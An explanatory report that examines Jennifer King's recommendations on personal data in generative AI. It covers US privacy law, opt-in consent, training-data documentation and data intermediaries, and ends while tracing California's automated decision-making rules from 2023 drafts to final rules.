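# Jennifer King's policy recommendations on personal data in generative AI and US privacy law

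## US privacy law when chatbots arrived, and where King comes in

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, studies what companies do with personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Her central claim about artificial intelligence is that the rights US privacy law gives people, such as seeing or deleting what a company holds on them, come too late. People can use those rights only once the company has the data, and AI developers need ever more of it. King and Meinhardt (2024) argue this at length in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, and much of what King has recommended since builds on it.

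The law she was criticizing had developed piecemeal. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States had no general federal privacy law, and it still has none. A bipartisan bill introduced that year never reached a floor vote. The country relied instead on a federal consumer protection agency, a handful of statutes for particular industries, and California law.

King is an information scientist whose doctorate, from the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, dealt with privacy and disclosure. Before entering academia, she worked in security and product management at internet companies, including Yahoo!. Stanford HAI's profile page, *Jennifer King*, lists research on digital consent, genetic privacy, location privacy and "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. She directed consumer privacy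 work at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society from 2018 to 2020, then became Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Her design research informs her policy work, much of which concerns what happens to people who never open the settings page.

### Rules for government files

Most privacy laws rest on the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), which began in the early 1970s as a proposed US federal code for computerized records about people. The code called for record-keepers to let people learn that a file on them existed, correct it, and stop the record-keeper from using it for another purpose. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, expanded the code into eight principles, which legislators around the world copied.

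Two ideas from this tradition matter most for AI. Data minimization means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means using the data only for that purpose, unless the person gives new permission. Applied strictly, the two ideas would stop a company from gathering whatever it can and deciding later to train a model on it.

King criticizes the FIPs for taking data collection for granted. Their drafters assumed that a state has to collect data about its citizens, which is reasonable because a tax office or a census cannot wait for each person's permission. They therefore asked how to make collection fair, not whether it should happen. Lawmakers then applied the same principles to private companies, and King and Meinhardt argue that the assumption carried over. It began to seem normal that a business may collect data by default and that anyone who minds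 has to opt out, although a shop or a search engine has no claim on people's data comparable to a tax office's.

This argument is a bit too simple as history. The 1980 version does contain a principle of limited collection, and advertising money would have pushed companies toward collecting everything whatever principles lawmakers had started from. King and Meinhardt themselves describe two decades of profiling people to sell ads. The argument is stronger as an account of what FIPs-based laws leave out. These laws give people procedures to follow after the fact, but nothing that amounts to a right to refuse and still use the service.

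The burden then falls on individuals, who must protect themselves by exercising their rights against one company at a time. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this "privacy self-management." Someone with hundreds of accounts cannot do this effectively, and she has no account at all with many of the firms that hold data on her. King and Meinhardt still want the FIPs as a baseline. They agree with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog that the principles are inadequate but invaluable.

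### Notice, consent and the FTC

American companies mostly meet their obligations by posting a privacy policy. Under this practice, known as notice and consent, anyone who uses a service counts as having agreed to the data collection described in its posted policy. But King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, cite research finding that consumers rarely read these policies, seldom understand them when they do, and would need hundreds of hours to read all the ones that apply to them.

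The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, polices this arrangement. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes one policy and follows another is deceiving its customers. The FTC's power depends heavily on what the company wrote, because a policy that reserves the right to use data "to improve our services" is hard to violate.

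The FTC has sometimes gone further and made companies delete their algorithms as well as their data. King and colleagues point to three companies that had trained AI systems on personal information, among them the former Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition. That remedy should worry chatbot developers, since a large model costs far more to rebuild than a photo app's face matcher. In July 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a detailed demand for information about its training data, but as of the 2025 study it had brought no privacy case against any developer of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. King and Meinhardt argued that existing US law is far too weak to rely on alone.

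### What HIPAA misses

Congress has passed privacy statutes for particular kinds of records, such as school files, data from children under 13, and video rentals. The best known is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them, so whether health information is protected depends on who holds it, not on how sensitive it is.

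HIPAA covers a clinic's copy of a patient's blood test results. It does not cover the same results when she types them into a general-purpose chatbot, along with her age, symptoms and medications, to ask what they mean, because the chatbot's developer is neither her doctor nor working for her doctor. HIPAA can apply to a chatbot that a hospital runs for its own patients. For the general-purpose chatbot, her protections are the developer's own privacy policy, which the FTC can enforce if the developer breaks it, and, in some states, state law.

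*Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) explains that all the state consumer privacy laws exempt data that HIPAA and similar federal laws already cover. The clinic's copy of the woman's blood test can therefore fall under different rules from the developer's copy, and more than half the states have no consumer privacy law to cover the developer's. King and colleagues conclude that the patchwork of federal laws leaves most of what people share with online services unprotected.

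### California's rights, and what they leave out

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which voters strengthened in 2020, is the broadest of the state laws, and all the big American chatbot developers have to comply with it when they serve Californians. It gives a resident the right

- to know what a business has collected about her;
- to have it deleted;
- to have errors corrected;
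- to opt out of its sale or sharing;
- to limit the use and disclosure of sensitive information, which includes health, genetic and biometric data, precise location, and the contents of emails and text messages.

A business may not treat a consumer worse for using any of these rights. California also has its own privacy regulator, which has since written rules on automated decisions.

King and colleagues stress that nothing in the list prohibits collection. The opt-out from sale does not stop a developer from keeping its users' conversations and training its own model on them, because the developer has not sold the data. The CCPA also includes data minimization and purpose limitation, which could in principle restrain that sort of reuse. But according to King and Meinhardt, there is no agreement on how much data is too much, so a regulator has a strong case only in egregious cases.

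The CCPA also excludes most personal information that is publicly available. King and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 legal analysis by Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig, give public records and social media profiles as examples. The exclusion matters especially for AI because developers built their large language models mostly from text scraped off the open web, and much of that text is about people. If someone's name, employer and old forum posts were scraped into a training set, her rights under the CCPA may not cover them. Americans who object to scraping have tended to argue copyright instead, which can help the author of a scraped page but does little for a person the page describes.

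Unlike any general US statute, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes anyone's personal data, including scraped public data. The regulation recognizes six bases. Consent is the strictest, since people can withdraw it later. "Legitimate interest" is the most flexible, because a company may proceed without asking if it needs the data for its business and does not seriously harm people's rights. Anyone who dislikes this has to object, so the rule still permits a fair amount of opt-out collection. King and Meinhardt give the example of Meta, which in 2023 moved its targeted advertising onto this basis and left Facebook and Instagram users to fill in an objection form. Even so, European regulators can enforce the legal-basis requirement before and during collection. In March 2023 Italy's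 data protection authority ordered OpenAI to cut off Italian users of ChatGPT. It lifted the order about a month later, after the company had explained how it trained on personal data and given people a way to refuse.

Other states have quickly followed California. King and Meinhardt counted 12 states with consumer privacy laws in 2023. Jones (2026) puts the number at 23 in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from a technology trade association. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, lists 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose narrower statute some counts exclude. Four of the 23 laws are not yet in force. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) gives start dates of January 2027 for Louisiana and Oklahoma, May 2027 for Alabama and January 2028 for Vermont.

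The number of state laws is a poor measure of their strength. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 state laws that existed in 2025, giving eight an F and none an A. EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) cites those grades in criticizing two of the newer laws. EPIC campaigns for tougher rules, and its grades reflect that. Businesses complain instead that the laws differ too much from state to state, though Solove finds more in common among them than the word "patchwork" suggests. Congress is unlikely to replace the state laws soon. Experts interviewed by Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* saw almost no chance of a federal statute this year.

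### The FTC comments of November 2022

King had proposed an alternative before chatbots became a mass product. In August 2022 the FTC published a notice, its *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022), to ask whether it should write general rules on how companies collect, use, keep and sell consumer data. Such rules would have bound whole industries in advance, whereas Section 5 cases reach one company at a time. King and five others at Stanford, including Meinhardt, replied on November 21. They signed as individuals, though Stanford HAI hosts their reply, *Response to the Request for Comments on Trade Regulation Rule* (2022).

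In much of the reply, King and her co-signers object to a single question, in which the agency asked whether data minimization and purpose limitation would "unduly hamper" algorithmic decision-making. They thought the agency was assuming the answer. They pointed out that companies in Europe had been working under both principles since 2018, and that several studies had matched the performance of data-driven systems using less data. They also listed techniques developers can use, such as dropping input variables that add nothing to a prediction, or federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without first pooling the raw data.

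They acknowledged that many of these techniques had worked only in laboratory settings with simplified assumptions. They also noted that when minimization reduces accuracy, the loss tends to fall on minority groups, and that a company with no data on race or sex will find it hard to check its system for discrimination. They considered none of these problems insurmountable. Much of the evidence came from recommendation systems and similar predictive models, a limit that matters more now than it did then. That evidence could not establish that a general-purpose language model would perform as well with restricted data, and King and Meinhardt later accepted that the biggest improvements in AI to date had come with access to very large amounts of training data.

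The Stanford HAI comments also made several concrete requests:

- Companies should delete most consumer data by default after a reasonable period, unless the person explicitly opts in to longer storage. One of the signers had discovered that Amazon still held her orders from 1999, complete with addresses and long-expired credit card details.
- The FTC should not judge purpose limitation by notice and consent, because a company could then write a policy vague enough to cover any use it later thought of.
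- Developers should run automatic filters for names, addresses, card numbers, faces and the like before they store a dataset, and should treat private data that slips through as a bug to fix.

King and her colleagues thought limits on collection would not be enough, since companies would still want the data. They therefore asked the FTC to support data intermediaries, which would manage people's data for them, negotiate with each service, and refuse collection outright if the person preferred. They also wanted public investment in shared datasets modeled on Mozilla's Common Voice, to which volunteers knowingly contribute recordings of their speech.

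In their comments, King and her co-signers argued that open data already served most training needs better than private customer data. Their best example was speech recognition. In 2007 Google had said it was running a free telephone directory service partly to collect voices for its speech recognition work. By 2022, OpenAI had reached state-of-the-art speech recognition with audio from across the web, and it had no consumer products to collect data from. King and her co-signers added that they were not endorsing mass scraping, but their position was awkward even then, because web data includes many people who never agreed to be in it. The example also dated quickly, since OpenAI released a consumer product, ChatGPT, nine days after the comments.

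## The February 2024 white paper: opt-in collection, training-data records and data intermediaries

Before ChatGPT, policymakers debating AI regulation mostly worried about outputs, such as whether a hiring or sentencing tool treated people fairly. Chatbots and image generators made people ask whose data the systems had been trained on. King and Caroline Meinhardt addressed that question in their white paper, fifteen months after the comments to the FTC. They proposed that companies ask people before collecting their personal data, that developers keep records of what they train on, and that regulated intermediaries negotiate for the public.

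### Harms that no single person can fix

King and Meinhardt predicted that AI would give companies even more reason to collect data than advertising had. Developers usually get better results from more data, provided it is representative, and they can't know in advance which variable will be useful. They therefore have reason to collect data before they know how they will use it, especially when competitors are collecting it too.

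King and Meinhardt did not think that more data is always better. Their examples included two projects from 2023. TinyStories, a small set of synthetic children's stories, was enough to teach small models coherent English. Koala was a Berkeley chatbot tuned on curated data, and its creators called it competitive with ChatGPT. Neither example proves much about doing without scraped data, because both relied on models already trained on it. Researchers generated TinyStories with OpenAI's large models, and Koala was built on LLaMA, which Meta had trained mostly on text from the web.

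A model can harm people whose data it was trained on, for example by memorizing someone's phone number and giving it to a stranger. It can also draw inferences about people who are not in its training data. Suppose an insurer's model learns from other customers that a certain pattern of shopping tends to precede diabetes. A woman who shops that way may pay more for cover. She can't fix this by having her data deleted from the training set, because the set never included it.

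Such inferences, repeated across a population, sort whole groups of people for jobs, housing, credit and police attention. King and Meinhardt add the less tangible harm that people who expect companies to record them everywhere stop believing they can have any anonymity in public, online or on the street.

Rights that people exercise one company at a time do little about these problems. The paper's main conclusion is therefore that a law built on the FIPs is necessary but not sufficient. The paper criticizes existing rules on automated decisions for similar reasons, and cites the legal theorist Salomé Viljoen, who argues that governing data responsibly requires collective institutions.

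### The federal bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, introduced in the House in June 2022 after long bipartisan negotiations, was the closest Congress had come to a general privacy law. It would have limited the collection, use and sharing of personal data to what was "necessary and proportionate", strengthened civil rights protections, and required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data. King and Meinhardt expected later bills to follow it closely.

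They still thought it would have left collection by default in place, because companies could have collected non-sensitive data until people opted out. They also did not expect a law of this kind to stop every developer from training on scraped pages, data bought from brokers, or customer records collected for other purposes.

This is a harsh reading of the bill. A ban on unnecessary collection restrains a company in advance, whether or not anyone opts out, so the bill's effect depends heavily on how strictly a regulator reads "necessary". King explained her doubts the next month in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Privacy in an AI Era* (2024). She said companies like Amazon and Google do so many different things that they can justify collecting a lot of data. She thought the problem was real but could be overcome, and called minimization rules critical.

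King and Meinhardt wanted Congress to pass a privacy law and to go beyond it. They wrote that AI regulation without comprehensive privacy legislation would be "a job half-finished". The EU could leave privacy largely out of its AI Act because the GDPR already covered personal data in AI systems. If Congress copied only the AI Act, the United States would have rules for AI products but no general law on the personal data that went into them.

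### Opt-in by default

Under the first proposal, every account would start at its strongest privacy setting, as recent children's privacy legislation requires for minors, and the user could then loosen it. Regulators would decide which uses a company may even ask about, and how specific the question must be. A company might have to say, for instance, whether it wants the data to train one product or any model. In the interview, King said that companies should collect nothing about people browsing the web until they make an affirmative choice, such as opening an account. She said the present default arose because the industry had convinced the FTC about 20 years earlier that opt-in would make a commercial internet impossible.

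Europe has already tried opt-in consent for cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser and that advertisers use to follow people from site to site. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 led each website to request consent separately, through a cookie banner. King and Meinhardt treat this as the failure to avoid. The banners appear too often, present trivial and serious risks the same way, and annoy people who mostly don't know what a cookie does. Stricter consent rules under the GDPR have since led websites to add "reject all" buttons, but people are interrupted as often as before.

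The design of the banner also affects how often people consent. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, describe an earlier experiment in which 40 Americans responded to eight banner designs. They consented 55% of the time overall, and 77% of the time when the banner had no button for refusing at once. The sample was small, but companies could easily game an opt-in law that lets them design the consent request.

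King and Meinhardt want people to face fewer requests for consent to data collection, and want software to answer most of the requests that remain. People would set their preferences once, and the software would send them to each service they used. Browser opt-out signals are an early, limited version of this.

### Apple's tracking prompt

King and Meinhardt's model for asking for consent is the prompt Apple introduced in April 2021. iPhone apps must ask users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites, and users answer by tapping one of two buttons. Previously, apps could track anyone who had not found and changed a setting. King and Meinhardt reported that about 70% of users refused, with higher refusal rates in the United States and Europe.

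That figure comes from Adjust, a mobile analytics company, and was already falling. Adjust's *App tracking transparency opt in rates* reports that 34% of users agreed to tracking in the second quarter of 2023, up from 29% at the previous count, so 66% refused. The share who agreed was 24% in the United States and 20% in Germany. *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites earlier Adjust figures of 16% agreeing in May 2021 and 25% in the company's 2022 report. In her interview, King cited marketing industry estimates of 80% to 90% refusing, which fit the prompt's first months better.

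By April 2025 another analytics firm, AppsFlyer, put the rate of agreement at 50%, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025). The two companies may count different apps and users, which could explain part of the increase from 34% to 50%, but Adjust's own figures also rise at every reading. Most people did say no when King and Meinhardt made that claim, but this may no longer be true.

Kraft and his co-authors measured the effect on advertising, using data on billions of ad impressions in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that apps could track fell from 73% to 18%. That is lower than Adjust's 24% partly because it includes people whom apps never asked.

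Some of that drop reflects the wording of Apple's prompt rather than what people want. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own personalized ads. The prompt for other companies lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. King and Meinhardt want strict oversight of how companies word such requests. To be consistent, a regulator would also have to object to wording that pushes people toward refusal.

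European competition authorities did object to Apple's tracking prompt, but on different grounds. In February 2025 Germany's Bundeskartellamt took the preliminary view that Apple might be illegally favoring itself. Apple settled the case in August 2026. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple will make the prompt's wording and appearance neutral in almost all EU countries, and that France and Italy had already fined it €150 million and €98.6 million. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol, and publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Apple maintains that the old prompt was clear and that German data protection authorities agreed. In October Poland's authority also ordered changes,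 according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). Refusal rates under the neutral prompt will be better evidence for King's argument than anything available in 2024.

A more serious limit of the prompt as a model for AI is that it covers only tracking across different companies. A publisher can still follow people within its own apps, and a chatbot developer does not have to show the prompt to train on its own users' conversations.

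### What asking first would cost

Apple's change also gives some idea of the price of opt-in. Kraft and his co-authors found that advertisers paid 51% more for an impression they could track. If an untrackable impression costs 1, the average American impression on an Apple device was worth

0.73 × 1.51 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.37

before the change, and

0.18 × 1.51 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.09

after it. That is a fall of about a fifth, and Kraft and colleagues put the loss of revenue from Apple users at 21%. One of the three runs Kayzen, an advertising technology company, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

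App developers adapted, however. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's store with Google's over eighteen months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but the numbers recovered within weeks. Developers moved slightly away from advertising tools and toward payments. The study had no data on profits or ad revenue. Its result is therefore compatible with Kraft's, since publishers may have earned less and carried on.

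Neither study measured how requiring developers to ask for data affects their language models. King and Meinhardt predicted that resisting ubiquitous data collection would not cripple data-intensive industries. They conceded that it might slow some progress in AI, but wrote that "this may be a feature, not a bug", because many people already worried that AI was moving too fast to be safe.

That reply can only persuade people who already want a slowdown. It also addresses the safety worry poorly, because limits on personal data would hold back a model that reads heart scans at least as much as one that finds security holes in software.

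Jennifer Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, made the opposing case in a 2024 statement to leaders of a House AI task force. She wanted a federal privacy law aimed at defined harms and malicious uses, and she did not count collection in itself as a harm. She argued that AI depends on large amounts of data, even if data minimization may have looked like good practice in the internet era. Larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, she said, and sensitive data can make medical models more accurate. She pointed to Europe, where Meta, Google and ChatGPT had faced delays over matters such as how they obtained consent. She thought the law should mostly let consumers choose their own trade-offs and should intervene where harm has occurred or is very likely, particularly if it can't be undone.

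Her point about bias is good, and King and Meinhardt partly accept it, as they did in their comments to the FTC. The European delays are weaker evidence. Delays have drawbacks, but Italy's brief block on ChatGPT led to a way for users to refuse the use of their data for training.

The main difficulty with a harm-based law is proof. The woman with the higher insurance premium would have to learn that a model had raised it, find out what data the model had used, and show that this counted as a harm. If regulators can't trace harms to their source, they will rarely be able to apply such a law. An opt-in rule avoids that problem because it applies when data is collected, before any harm occurs, though it will also block some collection that would have hurt nobody.

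Under opt-in collection, if only a fifth of a company's users agree to share their data, the company may still learn enough to make predictions about the other four-fifths. Individual permission, however well designed, does not stop the harms King and Meinhardt identified, which spread beyond the people who hand over data.

Opt-in could also entrench the largest companies. King and Meinhardt acknowledge that firms with large stores of consumer data already have an advantage in AI. Strict purpose limitation would reduce that advantage, but a company with a billion users can ask all of them for new permission, while a startup has few users to ask. Their remedy is public data, which is part of the second proposal.

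### Records for training data

King and Meinhardt want regulators to treat the making of a dataset as a supply chain, from collection to deletion. Developers would have to document where their training data came from and, for personal data, whether the people it relates to consented. They would also have to show that their training matches what they specifically told people when they collected the data.

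The white paper uses a distinction drawn by the researchers Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna. *Data subjects* are the people whose data is in the training set, and *model subjects* are the people about whom the finished model makes decisions. For a hiring tool trained on old résumés, past applicants are data subjects and today's applicant is a model subject. Regulators had concentrated on model subjects because people complain about unfair decisions. Data subjects often don't know that their data was used. Even someone who sees a chatbot print her address can't easily tell whether the model memorized it, inferred it or made it up.

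King and Meinhardt did not want lawmakers to choose a documentation method yet, because the existing ones were all immature. They suggested trying several in regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test a practice with the regulator before any rule binds the whole industry. Records make it possible to enforce a prohibition but do not create one, and King and Meinhardt admitted that they could not say when documentation would reveal that a system should not be built.

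Recording consent could also create a privacy problem. The white paper suggests new technical standards that would let people identify their own data and mark how others may use it, but a label that ties a person to everything she has posted would be very useful to anyone who wanted to profile her.

Huddleston opposes transparency mandates. She argues that disclosure could expose intellectual property, since how a company uses data is often part of its competitive value, and could give officials a way to pressure companies. She also doubts that one disclosure format could suit both a chatbot and a tool that looks for heart disease in an eye scan. She would rely on customers and industry to push companies to explain their practices. In the Stanford HAI interview, however, King did not find it acceptable that people currently depend on AI companies "choosing to do the right thing".

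King and Meinhardt wrote in early 2024 that European disclosure rules for training data covered only high-risk systems. The final AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the web domains the developer scraped most, and any use of its own customers' data. Regulators and journalists can use the summary to decide where to look. It is much less than King and Meinhardt asked for, because it does not record anyone's consent and people cannot learn from it whether their own posts are in the training set.

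The second proposal also calls for investment in ethically sourced datasets because, the authors write, "it's hard to compete with free and unregulated data". The FTC comments made a similar call, but here the authors want private as well as public investment, so that lawful data becomes cheaper, safer and better than scraped data. They link this to a National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared public infrastructure that King and three Stanford colleagues had set out in 2021. Such datasets would help startups and universities most. Scraping costs so little that it will be hard to make them cheaper unless the law makes scraping riskier.

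### Data intermediaries

The third proposal develops the idea of data intermediaries from the FTC comments. An intermediary could be a trust, a cooperative or a business, with software to handle each request for a member's data. It would owe its members fiduciary duties, meaning a legal obligation to put their interests first. King and Meinhardt doubt that a technology platform could take on these duties credibly, because its interests conflict with its customers'. An intermediary with many members could also bargain on their behalf, as a union does.

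They prefer that people license their data rather than sell it. Paying people for their data was somewhat popular at the time. Andrew Yang had made it part of his 2020 presidential campaign, and startups were offering to broker the sales. But a seller gets one small payment and permanently loses control of the data. A person who licenses her data keeps control of the terms and can still get some benefit, although the end of the license does not by itself remove her data from a model already trained on it.

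Few consumers had access to a data intermediary in 2024. King and Meinhardt noted that most work on intermediaries focused on dealings between businesses, and King told her interviewer that a consumer version would be harder, though not impossible. Their examples were modest. Consumer Reports' app Permission Slip sends companies requests to delete a person's data or stop selling it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had spent several years on Solid, a system of personal data stores that outside services would ask permission to use.

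The obstacle is partly technical. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to move their data between services, but moving a social media history to a competitor remains impractical, partly because a thread of posts belongs to several people. King and Meinhardt think a standard for a core set of personal data would be easier to achieve. They also warn that badly regulated intermediaries could become a new class of data brokers.

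The commercial obstacle looks larger, because a company has no reason to negotiate for data it can collect without asking. Intermediaries will therefore have little leverage until something like the opt-in rule exists. Even then, they could bargain only over data that a company needs their members' permission to get, which excludes text already scraped from the open web.

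## California's privacy law and automated decision rules, 2023 to 2026

California already has a regulator that works only on privacy, as King wants. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) through the 2020 ballot measure that strengthened the CCPA. Most other states leave enforcement of their privacy laws to an attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce. King and Meinhardt valued the California model because the agency can write binding rules and probably has more in-house expertise than most attorneys general. They thought the agency was therefore freer to issue guidance early and to address new problems involving both AI and personal data.

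The agency also brings cases. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) describes the agency's settlement with Tractor Supply, a farm-supply retailer, and reports that hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions were in progress. Many of the companies did not yet know they were targets.

Its most ambitious project has been a set of rules on automated decision-making, the use of software to make decisions about people with little or no human involvement. The package also covers risk assessments, in which a company documents the privacy risks of a planned use of personal data. King and Meinhardt wrote about early drafts, which the agency later cut back considerably.

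### The 2023 drafts

In February 2023 the agency invited public comments on its planned rules. That November it published discussion drafts, which *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023) summarizes. The drafts would give people notice that a business was using automated decision-making technology, a right to opt out, and a right to information about its use.

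The CPPA's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (December 2023) defined automated decision-making technology very broadly, to include any software that processes personal information and uses computation, even as one part of a system, to make a decision or help a human make one. Read literally, this definition covers a spreadsheet that ranks a sales team.

A business would have had to complete a risk assessment before selling personal information, processing sensitive information, profiling workers or students, or tracking people in public places. The board was also considering whether to require an assessment before companies used personal information to train AI that could be used to operate generative models, including large language models. That requirement would have applied directly to chatbot developers.

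Under the draft, a company could not describe its purpose as "to improve our services", the kind of vague phrase that makes privacy policies hard to violate. If it benefited by selling data, it had to say so and estimate the profit if possible. It also had to consider harms ranging from higher prices to the chilling of free speech. If it was training AI and had not consulted anyone outside the company, it had to explain why.

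### What King and Meinhardt thought was missing

King and Meinhardt agreed that an opt-out from automated decisions could be powerful. A company that receives thousands of job applications a month would also need a manual process for applicants who opted out, and it might conclude that the software was not worth the trouble.

King and Meinhardt objected that notices and opt-outs again leave people to protect themselves. A person has to understand what automated decision-making is, work out how their data might interact with a complicated system, and judge whether they would be better off without it. King and Meinhardt compared this to labels on genetically modified food, which leave shoppers to judge a difficult question they may know little about. An applicant who opts out of the software could even end up with a human process that is more arbitrary or more biased.

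They still thought the right to opt out was crucial for people who do not want a machine to judge them. But they preferred strict limits on AI systems that damage the privacy of individuals or society, because these would also protect people who never opt out. Discrimination law does not provide this protection, since a system can treat everyone equally and still be terrible for privacy.

The rules were also unlikely to apply to most generative AI. They covered decisions such as whether someone gets a loan, which a chatbot does not make when it drafts emails or answers health questions, although its developer may hold far more personal data than a lender does.

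King and Meinhardt called risk assessments necessary and useful but doubted they would stop companies from releasing harmful products. Several large AI developers had already overridden their own lawyers and responsible innovation teams. Without a common standard, companies can end up "grading their own homework", and an assessment is only paperwork unless a regulator has the authority to act on a bad one. California's dedicated agency matters to the argument largely for this reason.

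King and Meinhardt's last complaint was that assessments tend to assume a company already has the data and is deciding how to use it. They suggested starting assessments before a company creates the product, and perhaps before it collects any training data. A developer that has already paid to assemble a dataset will be much less willing to conclude that it should not have done so.

### How the rules narrowed

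The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a somewhat tighter definition. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. An earlier version, the CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), defined the last phrase as using the software's output as a key factor in a human's decision. According to a CPPA fact sheet, people would also have had a right to notice and an opt-out when a business used their data to train such technology. This was probably the most valuable part of the draft for King's purposes, because it covered training as well as finished products.

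Businesses objected strongly. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, argued in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) that the agency was exceeding its authority and intruding on that of the legislature and governor. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly argued that the proposal turned a privacy law into excessive AI regulation, covered low-risk tools, and gave companies no time to adapt (ITIF, 2025).

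Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom also gave the agency feedback. In an April 2025 letter, he warned it about the costs of overreaching. State legislators had complained in February that AI policy was their job.

The complaint about low-risk tools had some merit. King and Meinhardt gave examples of software that the rules should not cover, such as a program that takes a customer's address, finds the nearest store and keeps no record of the location. A narrower definition of "decision" would have excluded such tools. In May 2025 the agency went further and also narrowed the definition of the technology covered. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) attributes the change to broad criticism of the previous draft.

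The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the National Law Review, a company stays outside the rules if its reviewers know how to interpret the output, analyze it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. This brings California close to the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

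The agency also dropped the opt-out from training. Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations on Risk Assessments, Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the agency deleted the words "artificial intelligence" as well.

Consumer and civil liberties groups had defended the rulemaking. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, called it "both timely and essential". One commenter feared that deleting the references to AI would let companies claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA disagreed in its published replies because the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition, and the agency seems right. The human-involvement test is a bigger gap, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a recruiter studied an applicant's score or just clicked through it.

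The board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the compliance dates: risk assessments became mandatory in January 2026, and the requirements for automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027. Nobody yet knows how many people will use the new rights, because those requirements haven't taken effect. King and Meinhardt critiqued the draft, which was broader than the final rules.

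### Two clauses the white paper praised

King and Meinhardt singled out two sections of the 2023 draft as attempts to fix the weaknesses they had described, and both sections remain in weaker form.

Under section 7154, companies that trained these systems for others to use had to explain in plain language what the technology was suitable for, give business customers the facts they needed for their own risk assessments, and document any safeguards against misuse. The remaining requirement, now in section 7153, is mainly to provide those facts, and it applies when the customer will use the technology for a significant decision. Developers of general-purpose chatbots will usually have no duties under it.

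The earlier Section 7155 prohibited a business from going ahead with any of the listed activities if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits to everyone, including the business. The final rules instead make restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of a risk assessment, in effect returning to the wording of the CCPA itself. A National Law Review article on the final rules stresses that goal, and a company must record whether it will proceed after weighing risks and benefits. But a regulator would find it much harder to make a case under this goal than under the earlier prohibition.

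Losing the prohibition matters less than it seems to, because section 7155 would also have left companies to weigh the harms and benefits of their own products, and few would have written that the harms were greater. The prohibition would have mattered mainly when the agency read an assessment and disagreed with it.

The agency will now see less of that reasoning. Under the 2023 draft, companies would have sent it a plain-language account of why the benefits outweighed the harms. Under the final rules, they send an attestation and a summary, first due in April 2028. The summary consists mostly of counts and categories. The agency or the attorney general can still demand the full report, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) explains, so a company can't rule out a review. That partly answers the complaint that companies grade their own homework, provided the agency asks for reports often enough.

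Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists six activities for which a business must complete an assessment before starting. One is processing personal information that the business intends to use to train certain technologies, which partly addresses King and Meinhardt's point about timing. However, those technologies are limited to software for significant decisions and systems such as facial or emotion recognition, and the agency removed generative models from the list. A chatbot developer may still need an assessment because it processes sensitive information, such as users' health details, but training a language model on personal data no longer requires one by itself.

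### A job applicant under the final rules

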